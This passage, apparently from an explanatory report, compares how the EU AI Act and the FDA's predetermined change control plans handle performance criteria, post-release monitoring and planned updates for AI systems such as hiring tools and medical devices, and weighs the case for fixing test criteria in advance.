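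A quality management standard can describe how a provider should organise its testing, but it does not limit how often a hiring tool may reject a good applicant. In the meantime, there is some national guidance, such as the accuracy guideline from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, which includes a section on choosing metrics.

### Monitoring and planned changes in the EU

After release, providers must collect and analyse data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 72* page. They must include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a template, which the amending law made voluntary. Article 72 formally took effect in August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

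The hiring tool's provider would depend on the rail operator for much of this data, because only the operator knows how often its recruiters override the ranking and how the people they hire turn out. Providers will also have to report serious incidents to national authorities, such as a death or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission asked for comments on draft guidance about these reports in its *AI Act* (2025) consultation.

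A system needs a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*, which is a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For example, if the provider starts to sell the hiring tool for deciding promotions, the tool counts as a new system, according to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page.

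Systems that keep learning would be impractical to sell if every change required a new assessment. Article 43 therefore exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment. The provider could state that the tool will learn from each quarter's recruitment data, describe the limits on changes, and explain how it will check that the tool still meets the 5 per cent threshold.

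The exemption mentions only systems that continue to learn after release. Most language models do not, and their developers replace one version with another. But the definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the provider planned in the first assessment, so a planned replacement may not need a new assessment either. A provider that relied on this reading would still need a precise plan, because an assessor could not test a plan such as "we will install better models when they become available".

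### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

US law has a more developed procedure for planned changes. At the end of 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one. The FDA set out its expectations in non-binding guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024).

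The maker first describes the specific changes it plans. It might retrain the software on more data to improve accuracy, adapt it to images from another brand of scanner, or adjust it for a particular group of patients. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, and the maker must be able to test each one.

The plan then gives a protocol for each change, covering how the maker will collect data and keep test data separate from training data, when and how it will retrain the software, which tests the new version must pass, and how it will release the update and inform users. The plan also assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how one change could affect another. If a new version fails a test in the protocol, the maker cannot use the plan to release it.

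A 2019 FDA discussion paper illustrates the boundary with hypothetical software that monitors intensive-care patients for signs of instability. The maker plans to reduce false alarms without missing more real cases, and can release an update that does so. It then finds that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead. The plan did not cover this claim, so the maker needs a new review before advertising it. Changing the plan also generally requires a new submission.

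Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020, was an early device with such a plan. It helps people without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart by showing them how to move the probe and checking whether the image is good enough. In a trial by Narang and colleagues (*JAMA Cardiology*, 2021), eight nurses with no ultrasound experience used it to scan 240 patients. Cardiologists judged that 98.8 per cent of patients had images good enough to assess the size and function of the left ventricle (the heart's main pumping chamber) and to check for fluid around the heart, and that 92.5 per cent had images good enough to assess the size of the right ventricle.

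The trial measured the original software, and an update needs its own pass mark. Suppose the maker, in an invented example, wants to support another company's ultrasound machine. A new trial with 240 patients would be slow, so the protocol could use stored images from that machine that cardiologists have already judged. The software might have to agree with the cardiologists on at least 90 per cent of these images, and do no worse than before on images from the old machine. If it agreed on only 88 per cent, the maker could not release the update under the plan. If the maker wanted the software to diagnose faulty heart valves, it would need a new submission, however well the software performed.

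The test on stored images is a proxy for what the trial measured. It shows whether the software recognises a good image, but not whether a nurse can get one by following its directions. If the update changed those directions, a protocol with only this test would be inadequate.

### The FDA's work on real-world performance

In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real-world use. It asked which measures people use, where their data come from, how they detect a decline, what level of decline should trigger action, and how users' behaviour affects the results. It said the request did not propose new requirements.

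Choosing the trigger is difficult because hospitals often lack a reliable record of the right answer. The maker of a sepsis warning system can count its alerts every day but, as with the Epic model, cannot easily tell how many are correct. A monitoring rule could also be too sensitive. If it has a 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm about a device in any week, it has about a 41 per cent chance of raising at least one in a year.

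### Who sets the pass mark and who checks it

| | Hiring tool in the EU, from December 2027 | US medical device with an authorised change plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the pass mark | The provider | The maker proposes it, and the FDA can reject it |
| Who checks the first version | The provider | The FDA |
| Who checks a planned update | The provider | The maker, using the protocol the FDA authorised |
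| What requires a new assessment | An unplanned change that affects compliance, or a new purpose | A significant change outside the plan, or a change to the plan |

Part of the difference comes from the kind of product. An AI medical device in the EU goes through the assessment procedure in medical-device law, which often involves a notified body. From August 2028, that assessment will also cover the AI Act's requirements, though the Commission can limit those that device law already covers.

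In both systems, the company knows most about its product and proposes the measure. The FDA's review lets an outsider object before anyone knows whether an update will pass. The hiring tool's provider faces no such check. A national authority can investigate later and may find that the chosen threshold was unsuitable, but applicants might already have lost jobs because of it.

### The case for fixing criteria early

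The best argument for fixing criteria before a test is that it prevents people from choosing whichever measure gives the result they want. Suppose a poor system has a 5 per cent chance of passing any one test by luck, and its provider can choose among ten independent tests. The chance that it passes at least one is

1 − 0.95^10 = 40 per cent

A provider that names one test beforehand has only the original 5 per cent chance of passing a poor system. Naming the test first matters even when the people involved are honest, because after months of work on a hiring tool they can easily convince themselves that the measure on which it did best was the important one all along.

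Medical research offers some evidence that fixing the main outcome in advance has a large effect on results. In a 2015 paper in *PLOS ONE*, Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large US trials of heart disease treatments. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary care was also improving, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit.

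Registration works because somebody else holds a dated copy of the criterion. An authorised change plan gives the FDA such a copy, but Article 9 does not require the hiring tool's provider to give one to anyone. The provider could still choose to send its metrics and thresholds to a customer or an auditor before the test.

However, a criterion fixed early can still be too lenient. A provider can decide in advance that its tool may reject 30 per cent of good applicants, and the tool can then pass without anyone changing the criterion. Somebody still has to judge whether the threshold suits the tool's purpose.

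### The case against

The main argument against fixing criteria early is that people then have to keep using a measure after they have found its faults. If a hospital's contract had defined sepsis by billing codes, the hospital would have had to keep the measure that made the Epic model look better than it was. The evidence of criteria drift suggests that even careful people will overlook some requirements until they see a system's outputs.

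Formal approval can make the problem worse by making corrections more expensive. Suppose a device maker finds that its test on stored images misses an important kind of error. It can add an internal test and hold back updates that fail it. But to replace the original test with a better one that gives different results, it will probably need a new submission. A small company might keep the old test to avoid the expense.

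The AI Act seems to have the opposite weakness, because a provider that changes only its metric does not appear to need a new conformity assessment. The Act requires one after a substantial modification, which it defines as a change to the system. The provider can therefore replace a bad measure with a good one quickly, but it could also replace a measure that its system has begun to fail. Article 9 requires regular review of risks and Annex IV requires records of the metrics, so an authority could ask for the reasons, but nobody has to approve the change first.

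The case for fixing criteria is strongest between choosing a test and seeing its result, while the case against concerns what happens after people have learned from the result. A rule can therefore forbid revisions during a test and allow them between tests. If the hiring tool fails and the provider thinks the measure was wrong, the provider can record the failure, explain what was wrong with the measure, write a new criterion and test again with applicants it has not used before. This takes time and more data, and a company about to miss a launch date will be tempted to skip it.

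### General-purpose models

Both regimes assume that the company knows what its product is for. The developer of a *general-purpose model*, which can perform many different tasks, often doesn't know this. The same language model may rank job applicants, answer refund requests and help a student with chemistry. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, notes that intended purpose is a typical concept in product-safety law but fits such systems badly. If performance means the ability to achieve an intended purpose, it can't be tested for a model that has no particular purpose.

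The AI Act deals with this partly by giving general-purpose models separate rules that depend on their capabilities. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not asked for harmonised standards for these models by October 2026. The Commission instead points developers to a code of practice, but following it does not give them the presumption of legal compliance that following harmonised standards would.

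Whoever gives a model a high-risk use must choose the metrics and thresholds for that use. If a company builds a hiring tool on a general-purpose model, the company is the tool's provider and needs a written agreement with the model's supplier about the information and technical access it will receive. If the rail operator itself turns a general chatbot into a system for ranking applicants, the operator becomes the provider. Under the 2026 amendment, the chatbot's original provider must then tell the operator about known limitations and failures and give it access for testing.

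The original provider doesn't have that last duty if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Bertuzzi reported in January 2025 that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their usage policies. Such exclusions could discourage unsuitable uses, but an operator that ignored the policy would have to test the system without help from the company that knows it best.

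Even thorough testing by a downstream company covers only one version of the model. If the supplier replaces that version, as OpenAI did with an update that made GPT-4o more agreeable, the hiring tool may behave differently although its developer changed nothing. The developer can ask the supplier to keep the tested version available, or plan the replacement in advance and repeat the tests before switching. It can do neither if its agreement lets the supplier change the model without notice.

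Under US law, whether software counts as a medical device also depends on its intended use. Software that its maker intends to diagnose disease is generally a medical device, while a general-purpose chatbot that its maker does not promote for medical purposes usually is not, even if many people ask it about their symptoms. The FDA can require evidence for a specific claim about a heart scan, but it has no comparable claim to test when a user describes chest pain to a general assistant and follows the answer.
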